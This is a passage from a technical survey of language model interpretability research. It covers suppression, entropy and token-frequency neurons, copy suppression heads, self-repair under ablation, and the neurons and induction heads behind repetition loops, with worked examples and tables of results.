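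In larger models, suppression seems more spread out across attention heads. In tests of list questions on 8B and 7B models, Yan and Jia counted how often each head raised possible answers and how often it lowered answers already given. Heads that did more of one tended to do more of the other, and most did a moderate amount of both. This doesn't rule out a specialist like L10H7 in such models, but nobody seems to have shown one with a comparable test on ordinary text.

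### Entropy neurons lower confidence in every prediction

An entropy neuron changes how sure a model is without favouring any particular token. It does this through $s$, the divisor in the final layer norm. Suppose a neuron adds a vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The dot products that give the logits stay the same, but the stream is now longer, so the divisor is larger and every logit shrinks towards zero. If the added vector is $r$ times as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, the new divisor is

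$$s' = s\sqrt{1 + r^2}.$$

To halve all the logits, $r$ must be about 1.73, so the neuron has to write a large vector.

In a made-up case with three tokens, halving has this effect:

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | 4 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.67 |
| love | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.24 |
| peace | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |

The order of the tokens is unchanged, but the model is less confident. The entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. If "war" is correct, the loss rises from 0.14 to 0.41, and if "peace" is correct, it falls from 4.14 to 2.41. This neuron lowers whichever token is most probable, whereas a neuron that suppresses years lowers year tokens even when they are already improbable.

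Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron while studying those with unusually large weights. Neuron 945 in the last layer of their GPT-2 medium model had the 15th-largest weights in the network, yet its logit effects varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the layer norm's divisor rose sharply and the output distribution flattened, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Katz and Belinkov had noticed neurons of this kind earlier and guessed that they add a constant bias.

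Neuron 2882, in the layer before, writes in nearly the opposite direction to neuron 945 and makes the distribution sharper. In some cases, a higher activation of neuron 945 also made the model more confident. This may be because the residual stream already contained a large component in the opposite direction, so adding the neuron's vector made the stream's vector shorter.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows where these neurons write. The unembedding matrix stretches some directions of the residual stream more than others, and a singular value decomposition lists the directions in order of stretch. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 directions, the stretch falls almost to zero after about the 755th. Six neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into the remaining directions. These barely used directions are surprising, since the network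 must fit information about 50,257 tokens into only 768, and Stolfo's group interpret them as something that training actively preserves.

Their main test replaced each neuron's activation with its mean twice, first letting the layer norm's divisor change and then holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference to the change in loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons. It made the change much smaller for the entropy neurons, so they act largely through the layer norm. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

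Three of the six neurons (584, 2123 and 2378) also appear in *Darkness Visible*, where 584 and 2378 are the suppression pair. Stolfo's experiment suggests that much of their effect comes from rescaling all the logits, so removing them can make wrong candidates more or less likely even though neither neuron acts specifically on those candidates.

### Entropy neurons on repeated text

Repeated text is useful for studying entropy neurons because a language model becomes very confident there. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens. On the second pass, loss and entropy fell sharply because induction heads found the earlier copy and predicted what came next. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed noticeably.

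To measure each neuron's effect, the researchers capped its activation in the second half at its average from the first half. Capping neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model much less sure of the repeat. Capping neurons 584 and 2123 slightly raised the entropy, so they normally make the model slightly more sure.

The researchers then forced the three strongest induction heads to attend only to the first token of the text, which effectively switches them off. Switching off one of them, L5H1, significantly lowered the activation of neuron 2378. With all three switched off, the activation fell almost to its level in the first half. The neuron responds to the heads that detect repetition, but it lowers confidence in general, not only in the repeated tokens.

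This reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong. One web page in their data misspells "mesotherapy" as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", GPT-2 small was confident that "otherapy" would follow, and neuron 2378 reduced the resulting spike in loss. When the model's confident prediction is right, the same neuron slightly increases the loss.

The neuron barely changes the ranking of tokens, so it cannot stop a repetition in a program that always picks the most likely token. If the program samples from the distribution instead, a flatter distribution makes a repetition less likely.

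### How the entropy result has held up

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* directly tests the mechanism. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the changing divisor in GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one layer norm at a time, training the models a little further after each replacement. If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, fixing it should disable them. In the original GPT-2 medium, ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss, but in the version with fixed divisors it had no effect.

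The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues suspect that other causes contributed, since a fixed divisor affects every layer. The altered model's loss on held-out web text was only 0.025 nats worse than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept ordinary layer norms. The varying divisor, and everything that works through it, therefore contributes little to the average prediction once a model has been trained further without it.

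Their measurements are also relevant to attention heads such as L10H7. A common estimate of a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit holds the divisor fixed, and in GPT-2 small it differed from the true direct effect by 49% on average across heads.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested whether they suppress copying from the prompt. Their prompts make a false statement and then begin to repeat it, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy", give the learned answer "France", or output something else. They set the activations of a few entropy neurons in the last layer to their averages, and did the same with 100 random sets of neurons for comparison.

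Few answers changed category: 0.1% in Pythia-1.4B, 0.5% in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 1.0% in Phi-1.5. The clearest shift was from other answers to copied ones.

| Model | Other answer becomes a copy | Same, random neurons | Learned answer becomes a copy | Same, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
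| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The table supports a weaker version of this claim. Replacing "France" with "Italy", their example of the effect, is rare, and in Llama-3-8B and Pythia it was rarer than with random neurons. The small numbers also make sense in theory, because the models always gave their most likely token, so a neuron that only rescaled the logits could never change an answer. The changes must come from the small direct effects these neurons have on particular tokens.

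Contrary to the original description, entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than most neurons in their layer, while those in GPT-2 have unusually large ones. Searches that begin with large weights could therefore miss neurons like Llama's. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) searched this way, choosing the ten neurons with the least varied logit effects from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. It found nearly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and concluded that they can't explain why the two models differ in confidence. But neurons with similar weights could still fire at different strengths, which could also change confidence.

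### Token frequency neurons

A model that has no idea what comes next can still do better than guessing evenly, because some tokens are far more common than others. Stolfo's group found neurons that move a prediction towards or away from this general frequency distribution. If $p^{\text{freq}}_i$ is the share of token $i$ in the training text and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the frequency direction is

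$$v_i = \log p^{\text{freq}}_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j} \log p^{\text{freq}}_j.$$

Common tokens have positive values and rare tokens negative ones. Adding $c$ times this list to the logits gives new probabilities

$$p'_i \propto p_i \left(p^{\text{freq}}_i\right)^{c}.$$

If "the" is 100 times as common as "river", then $c = 0.25$ multiplies the odds of "the" against "river" by about 3.2, and $c = -0.25$ divides them by the same factor. The neuron changes every logit a little, by an amount that depends on how common the token is.

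The researchers looked for such neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, whose training text is public. They mean-ablated each neuron and measured the change in loss. Then they repeated the ablation but restored the part of the logits that lies along $v$. If $l$ is the original list of logits and $l_{-n}$ the list without neuron $n$, the corrected list is

$$\tilde{l}_{-n} = l_{-n} + \frac{l \cdot v - l_{-n} \cdot v}{|v|^2}\, v.$$

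If the correction undoes much of the damage, the neuron was acting through the frequency direction. The correction did so for five highlighted neurons, and removing some of them changed the distance between the model's predictions and the frequency distribution about as much as removing some entropy neurons did. GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B also have neurons of this kind.

Neuron 417, one of the five, pushes common tokens down and rare ones up, because its output points against the frequency direction. Yet when it is more active, the model's predictions come closer to the general token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues explain this by the model's tendency to predict common tokens even more often than they occur. If "the" makes up 4% of a text and the model gives it 10% when unsure, lowering "the" moves the prediction towards the true frequency. Neuron 417 would probably fail the kurtosis test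 for suppression neurons, because its effect spreads across the whole vocabulary.

Two papers extend this work to rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that some neurons in the final MLP layer come to specialise in rare tokens during training. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) finds that a small group of neurons has an outsized influence on rare-token predictions, and that no equivalent group exists for common tokens. It also finds that these neurons fire in a coordinated way although they are scattered across the layer. Influence on rare tokens is a looser criterion than movement along $v$, because a neuron that suppressed only one group of rare tokens would also meet it.

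### Telling them apart

An experimenter can distinguish these mechanisms by checking which change cancels the effect. Holding the layer norm's divisor constant removes most of an entropy neuron's effect, and restoring the logits along the frequency direction does the same for a token frequency neuron. Removing the token's earlier occurrence from the text should cancel copy suppression. None of these changes should have much effect on a neuron that lowers the logits of year tokens wherever a year is plausible.

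| Component | Trigger | What it writes | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token detector (OPT, first half) | the current token is one of a few specific tokens | a vector that usually points away from those tokens | lowers the current token and close variants, raises common continuations |
| Suppression neuron (last layers) | often, a token from its group is plausible next | a vector that points away from the group | lowers a fixed group, such as years, whether or not the text contains any |
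| Copy suppression head (L10H7) | earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text | a vector that points away from that token | lowers whichever token that is |
| Entropy neuron (last layer) | varies; for neuron 2378, repeated text is one trigger | a vector in directions the unembedding ignores | shrinks or stretches all logits, keeping their order |
| Token frequency neuron (last layer) | no single known trigger | a vector along or against the frequency direction | shifts all tokens according to how common they are |

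## Why push a token down late instead of never predicting it?

Whenever earlier layers have raised the probability of "years" too far, a later layer can reduce the training loss by lowering it again, even though this looks wasteful.

### The gradient on a logit

If $y$ is the true next token, the loss at one position is

$$L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit of token $i$ gives

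$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is the true next token and 0 otherwise. Training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. At each position it therefore pushes a wrong token's logit down in proportion to the probability the model gave it, and the right token's logit up in proportion to the probability it lacked.

A neuron with activation $a$ and logit effect $\ell_i$ on token $i$ changes that token's logit by $a\,\ell_i$. Ignoring the final layer norm, the gradient on $\ell_i$ is the average over the training text of

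$$a\,(p_i - t_i).$$

Only positions where the neuron fires contribute to the average. If the average is positive, the model gives token $i$ more probability at those positions than its actual frequency there, and training lowers $\ell_i$. If it is negative, training raises $\ell_i$. Training stops changing $\ell_i$ when the predicted and actual rates agree. The same rule can therefore produce both prediction neurons and suppression neurons, and it can push down even a sensible continuation if the model gives it too much probability.

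The gradient also depends on how plausible the token is. When no year follows, the gradient pushing years down is at most 0.001 if the model gave them a total probability of 0.001, compared with 0.6 if it gave them 0.6. Positions where a year is implausible therefore have almost no influence on a neuron that suppresses years. This would explain why suppression neurons fire mostly where their tokens are plausible, and why those tokens often come next.

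### A correction from 0.6 to 0.4

Suppose that in some set of contexts the earlier neurons give years a total probability of 0.6, but a year follows only 40% of the time. Adding the same amount $c$ to the logit of every year multiplies the odds of a year by $e^c$. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and should be 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so the best correction is

$$c = \ln\frac{0.67}{1.5} \approx -0.81.$$

The table compares this shift with others, counting only the loss on whether the next token is a year.

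| Shift in the logits of years | Probability of a year | Loss if a year follows | Loss if it doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.754 |
| −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.694 |
| −0.81 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.673 |
| −2.00 | 0.17 | 1.78 | 0.18 | 0.823 |

At the best shift, the neuron saves 0.08 nats on average. It improves the prediction in three cases out of five and worsens it by the same amount in the other two, when the next token is a year. If it fires only in these contexts, 40% of its firings come just before a year. A neuron that lowers years by 2 is worse than no neuron, so a suppression neuron has to lower tokens by close to the right amount to be useful.

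The same gradient also reaches the earlier neurons, so training could weaken them. That fixes the error if they overshoot in every context, but not if they overshoot in some and undershoot in others. Suppose a prediction neuron in a middle layer fires after "in", and that a year follows 80% of the time in history articles and 40% of the time in cookery books. If the two are equally common and the neuron responds the same way to both, the best single probability for a year is 60%. A later layer with more information about the text can lower the logits of years by 0.81 in the cookery books and raise them by 0.98 in the history articles. This is one way to get late neurons of both kinds for the same tokens, though Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure whether the year neurons in GPT-2 work like this.

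### The ensemble hypothesis

Gurnee's group proposed a related explanation for why one network has several neurons that promote years and several that suppress them. Under their ensemble hypothesis, each neuron imperfectly estimates whether a year comes next, and the sum of the estimates is more reliable and better calibrated than any one of them. A suppression neuron would fire when a year is plausible but not certain.

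The benefit of averaging depends on the neurons' errors being independent. If four neurons each estimate the log-odds of a year with an error of standard deviation 1, their average has an error of 0.5 when the errors are independent, but still 1 when all four make the same mistakes. Nobody measured this for the year neurons. The nearest evidence is Lad and colleagues' probing experiment on the ending "-ing", where probes on several neurons did better than probes on one, so the neurons carry partly different information. But a probe learns its own weights for combining neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that the network combines them equally well.

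Gurnee and colleagues also considered other reasons why a network might have several neurons for one feature:

- Weight decay, the penalty on large weights during training, may favour spreading a computation over several neurons.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, rewards spare copies. In these models, though, it acts on the output of the MLP layer and not on single neurons.
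- Some neurons may be leftovers that were useful earlier in training.
- Neurons that look alike on a common feature may differ in the rarer features they also respond to.

Very few of the neurons they compared had duplicate weights, which they took as evidence for the last explanation and for ensembling.

The gradient argument suggests a more direct test of the calibration idea. An experimenter could remove all the neurons that suppress years, then compare the predicted probability of a year with its actual frequency at the positions where those neurons fired before removal. If the neurons correct an overestimate, the model should now assign years too much probability at those positions and about the same probability as before elsewhere.

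### From promotion to promotion and suppression

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that MLP layers work mainly by raising the logits of the right candidates rather than suppressing the wrong ones. They studied 2,000 Wikipedia examples in GPT-2 medium and WikiLM, a 16-layer model with a word-level vocabulary. In each layer, they took the ten neurons that added the largest vectors to the residual stream and computed how much each one changed the logit of a particular token.

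They looked at two kinds of event. In a saturation event, an MLP layer moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stays until the last layer. In an elimination event, an MLP layer moves the current top-ranked token out of first place. They took the largest such fall for each example. The table gives the highest, mean and lowest change among the ten neurons, averaged over events.

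| Model | Event | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

A few neurons strongly push up the winning token, while the pushes on the losing token roughly cancel out. Geva and colleagues concluded that a leading token usually loses its place because other tokens overtake it, not because neurons push it down.

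They also tested promotion by permanently switching on ten neurons in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". On prompts that tend to provoke abuse, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, a larger drop than with a filter on banned words. Promoting some words can therefore make others much less likely, as the softmax would suggest, but the model's perplexity also rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

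The table pools events from all layers, which weakens it as evidence against suppression. When Geva's group broke the results down by layer, they found that some of the most active neurons in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM strongly lowered the logit of the current top token. They traced the most extreme changes to 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2, which promote either very common or very unlikely tokens and are mostly active when the prediction is easy. A neuron that raises thousands of unlikely tokens lowers the top token relative to them, so the result could be described as either promotion or suppression.

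Gurnee and colleagues present their finding as a refinement of this view. In their account, late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing tokens. The network first makes positive predictions, and suppression neurons sharpen or calibrate the distribution at the very end.

### Residual sharpening

Lad and colleagues extended this into a hypothesis about the whole network. They propose that a language model goes through four stages between its first layer and its last:

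1. Detokenization: early attention heads combine nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the model builds up information about the text but makes little progress towards a prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the middle of the network, many neurons together turn that information into candidate tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the final distribution.

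One piece of evidence for the last stage is the high density of suppression neurons in the final layers. In all 11 models studied, the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream is also longest near the end. Even after prediction neurons start to thin out, the logit lens readout keeps moving towards the final prediction, in some models faster than before, so something else must be causing the change.

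Deleting a single layer or swapping two neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models usually left 72% to 95% of the model's top predictions intact. But swapping the last two layers in Pythia produced a nearly uninformative distribution, as did removing the first layer. Swapping the last two layers in the GPT-2 models largely preserved their predictions, so the final layer's position isn't equally important in every model family.

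This evidence doesn't isolate suppression neurons, because the last layers also contain entropy neurons, and deleting or moving a layer affects everything in it. The name "sharpening" fits only some of the results, because in several Pythia models the entropy of the logit lens readout rises in the final layers. Under the gradient argument, entropy can rise or fall, since lowering a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 makes a distribution flatter, while lowering an unwanted alternative's from 0.3 to 0.1 usually makes it sharper.

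Lad and colleagues add that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, so a given kind of token may follow a different course. Gerstner and Schütze tentatively link conditional enrichment neurons, a type of gated neuron, to the feature engineering stage, because these neurons add concepts related to the ones they detect. They think the few enrichment neurons in late layers reinforce existing predictions.

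### When a network seems to repair itself

If a suppression neuron corrects an overestimate, its activation should depend on how strong the prediction is. Ablating an earlier component can then lower the logit by less than that component added. Suppose an early component raises the logit of "1970" by 4, and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 70% of that, or 2.8, leaving a net increase of 1.2. When an experimenter removes the early component, the later neuron also stops lowering the logit. The logit therefore falls by only 1.2 instead of 4, as if the network had made up for 2.8 of the loss.

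This is one form of self-repair. Wang and colleagues noticed it in GPT-2 small with the John and Mary sentences. Removing the heads that copy "John" did less damage than expected, partly because L10H7 then had less to suppress. According to McDougall and colleagues, copy suppression explains 39% of the self-repair in this narrow task, so most of it has other causes.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of response in MLP layers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They then replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how each later layer changed its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. Two things happened:

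- A later attention layer sometimes promoted the answer more than before. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.
- Late MLP layers that normally lowered the top answer lowered it less.

The MLP response grew more important with depth, and it made up almost the whole response after an ablation at layer 23 of 32. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang's group had suspected that dropout caused the compensation, but this model was trained without dropout.

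A toy network from the same paper shows why ablation can't separate these two responses. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals some value $u$ and $f$ is the contribution of a later part. The experimenter ablates $x$ by setting it to zero. If $f = -x$, the later part erases whatever $x$ contributes, and $y$ is zero before and after. If $f$ is 0 normally and $u$ when $x$ is missing, the later part acts as a backup, and $y$ is $u$ before and after. Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, so the experimenter has to look at $f$ before the ablation to tell them apart.

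### Single neurons and the layer norm

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers on factual prompts to single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was partial and very uneven. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the original effect on another.

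Some of the compensation came from individual neurons in the last MLP layer. When Rushing and Nanda removed head L10H11 from Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most on a given token had usually been suppressing the correct token and now suppressed it less. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons compensated on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these may be the suppression neurons of Gurnee and colleagues, each active only where the tokens it suppresses might be predicted. That fits both sets of results, but they didn't check whether the same neurons pass the kurtosis test.

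Another part of the effect involves no later neuron. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream makes the stream shorter, so the final layer norm divides by a smaller number and every logit grows. With $S$ and $S'$ as the divisor before and after, and $\Delta DE$ as the change in the head's direct effect,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

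Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 15. If removing the head shrinks the layer norm's divisor by just 2%, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, and more than half of the head's effect seems to have vanished. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that the layer norm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had first assumed that models actively repair themselves, but this result made them suspect that many cases of self-repair are by-products of the ablation.

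### Counterweights

More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disputed the idea of repair itself. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were opposing the removed component all along. An ablation compares only two conditions, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. They therefore varied the signal in small steps.

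The task was to judge statements as true or false, with each true statement paired with a false version that differed in one detail. In four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the whole model's effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set the activation of these core neurons to a chosen "dose" $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal activation, at $-1$ it has its activation on the paired statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

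$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Counterweights have a negative slope $\gamma_r$ and oppose the core neurons, while relays have a positive slope and pass the core neurons' signal on. Of 81 later units, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. By contrast, the contribution of a unit that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then rise.

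The formula can also account for units that look like idle backups. A unit with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes 0 in the normal model and 1 when the core signal is absent, even though its response is a straight line throughout.

It also shows why ablation results vary so much. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which more than reverses the signal. If the activations are 1 and −1, setting it to zero gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal.

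The result agrees with earlier work by McGrath and colleagues and by Rushing and Nanda, who described late MLP neurons that suppress less when their target disappears. The dispute is over attention heads that seem to take over a lost function. In the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three did not fit, and Ahmad and colleagues didn't repeat the Chinchilla experiments in which a later attention layer became more important. Their main evidence covers one task and one answer position, and they chose the 81 units for having weights that favour or oppose words such as "true" and "lie", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. The layer norm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their task, far below the 30% estimated for single heads on ordinary text,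 which suggests that the mixture of causes depends on what the experimenter removes.

Other researchers still describe the same behaviour as repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a main circuit, looks for weak components that then become important, and argues that any causal explanation has to include them. A component that responds linearly could also pass this test, so the method identifies which components compensate but not why.

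Removing a neuron can make it seem less important than it is, because later suppression neurons may respond to the change. If the removed neuron promotes years, later neurons may then suppress years less, which offsets part of the loss. Removing one neuron that suppresses years makes years more likely, and the remaining suppression neurons in later layers may suppress them more. Removing the whole group at once reduces this second error. The last MLP layer has no later neurons to respond, so an experimenter who also holds the final layer norm's divisor fixed will measure the neuron's own effect on the logits.

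## Which neurons drive repetition, and does suppression hold it back?

Some neurons help to produce repeated text, and researchers have shown this by switching them off. Other neurons and attention heads push against a repeat, but nobody has shown that they keep a model's output from looping. Part of the difficulty is that "repetition" covers three different failures:

| Failure | Example | What the model does |
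|---|---|---|
| doubled token | "saw the the cat" | predicts the token it has just read |
| loop | the same sentence, phrase or list entry over and over | predicts the token that came next last time |
| breakdown after a long run of one token | a prompt of "poem" repeated many times, then unrelated text | stops repeating, although the prompt calls for it |

A neuron that lowers the probability of the token just read can help prevent doubled tokens and one-token loops, but not longer loops. It can't help with the breakdown, where the model repeats too little.

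*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* distinguishes tight loops, in which a Gemma 4 model repeats a short phrase word for word until it runs out of space, from soft loops, in which a numbered list continues but its entries become identical. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 entries right and gave "Volans" for the other 41.

In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues collected 700 problems that tend to make reasoning models loop, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Some models repeated a cycle of digits, and others repeated whole statements. The loop rate was 62% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1, a commercial model from 2025, in its reasoning mode. On ordinary competition mathematics, no model looped more than 10% of the time.

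### How a loop feeds itself

An induction head, which predicts whatever followed the current token last time, needs help from another head. Barez and colleagues explain this with the text "ABCAB", where the model has to predict what follows the second B:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer writes information about each token into the next position. The position of C therefore records that B came before it.
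2. At the second B, the induction head looks for a position that records a preceding B. It finds C, attends to it and raises the logit of C.

If the model writes C, the text becomes "ABCABC", and the same two steps now predict A, so the model's own output leads to the next repeat. Olsson and colleagues tested such heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by zeroing one head at a time while leaving the attention patterns of later heads unchanged. In small models without MLP layers, removing induction heads weakens in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. In larger models the mechanism is more complicated.

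Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, made an early measurement of how strongly earlier repeats encourage the next one. They trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia text, gave it a sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". They ran this test on 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

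On the second copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than on the first, even in the random strings. The probability then rose with almost every copy until it reached a ceiling. It rose faster and higher for sentences that started out more likely. This explains why programs that always pick the most likely token so often get stuck repeating themselves, since they write the sentences that reinforce themselves most. In Wikipedia, a sentence is immediately repeated only 0.02% of the time.

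The rise matters because a loop of several tokens continues only if every one of them repeats. Suppose a program samples from the model's distribution and the loop is ten tokens long. If each token repeats with probability 0.9, the chance of another full cycle is $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. With a per-token probability of 0.99 the chance is 0.90, and with 0.999 it is 0.99. If the per-token probability stayed constant, the model would write on average 0.5, 9 and 99 more full cycles in the three cases.

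In the reasoning models that Duan's group studied, the entropy of the prediction fell almost to zero when a loop began. In later cycles, the internal vectors for the same token were nearly identical across cycles, with a cosine similarity close to 1. A neuron's activation depends only on its input vector, so a suppression neuron that fails to break such a loop in one cycle will behave almost the same way in the next. The sentences also began to repeat in meaning before they repeated in wording. At that stage, a neuron that suppresses particular tokens would have no specific token to suppress.

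### Neurons that become more active in a loop

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui looked for the neurons behind repetition loops. They used Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and a Japanese model with 1.8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 1,000 repetitive texts, starting with ten randomly sampled tokens and then always choosing the most likely next token. A text counted as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They defined the onset of repetition as the point where the sequence appeared for the second time.

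They scored each neuron $n$ by

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n,$$

where $\bar{a}_n$ is its average activation over the 30 tokens after the onset and $a_n$ its average over the 30 tokens before. Only a small number of neurons had a very high score, and the activation of the top ones kept climbing as the repetition went on. When the researchers took the top 0.5% as repetition neurons, the last layer held the most in all four models, and a second, smaller peak appeared in the middle layers.

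They then intervened on texts they hadn't used for the scoring. Setting the repetition neurons to zero from the onset in 100 repetitive texts reduced the number that still contained a repetition by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons had a smaller effect. They also added 1.0 to the repetition neurons' activations from the 51st token of 100 texts that hadn't looped, and many of them then did. In one example about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then began to copy sentences from before the intervention. So these neurons seem to make the model copy earlier text, which is different from making it repeat the last token.

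Boosting random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer. Disturbing a network therefore often causes repetition, so an increase in loops after an intervention is weak evidence about the neurons involved unless intervening on a comparable random set causes fewer.

The score also has limits as a way of finding the neurons that promote repetition:

- It ignores what a neuron writes. A suppression neuron tends to fire when its tokens are likely, and in a loop the next token is nearly certain, so a neuron that opposes the repeat could also score highly.
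- It uses raw activations, so a neuron whose activations are large in general has an advantage over a quieter one.
- In gated models such as Gemma and Llama, an activation that goes from 0 to −3 gives a negative score, although the neuron may affect the output as much as one that goes from 0 to 3.

The interventions show that the high-scoring neurons promote repetition as a group, but not that every one of them does. Since the definition requires ten-token sequences, it would miss many doubled words.

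### The effect depends on depth

In-context learning also relies on noticing repeated patterns, so removing repetition neurons could damage it. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. The model saw ten labelled examples and had to label a new one. In the simplest task, strings like "X H X H" had one label and random strings like "Z E W F" had another. The researchers zeroed either 250 repetition neurons in the first, middle or last fifth of the network, or the 3% of attention heads that behaved most like induction heads.

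The table gives the change in recall, the share of patterned items that the model labels correctly, for each of the five tasks.

| Task | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeated pair of letters | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.43 | −0.77 |
| last letter repeated | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.56 | −0.77 |
| mirrored letters | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.68 | −0.75 |
| word categories, first set | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
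| word categories, second set | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.59 | −0.63 |

The late neurons matter a great deal for recognising patterns, while the middle ones hardly matter. Removing the late neurons generally improved the model's performance on items without a pattern, because it became less likely to treat them as patterned. When the model generated text, removing the late neurons cut the number of repetitive outputs by up to 40%. Removing the middle ones also reduced repetition.

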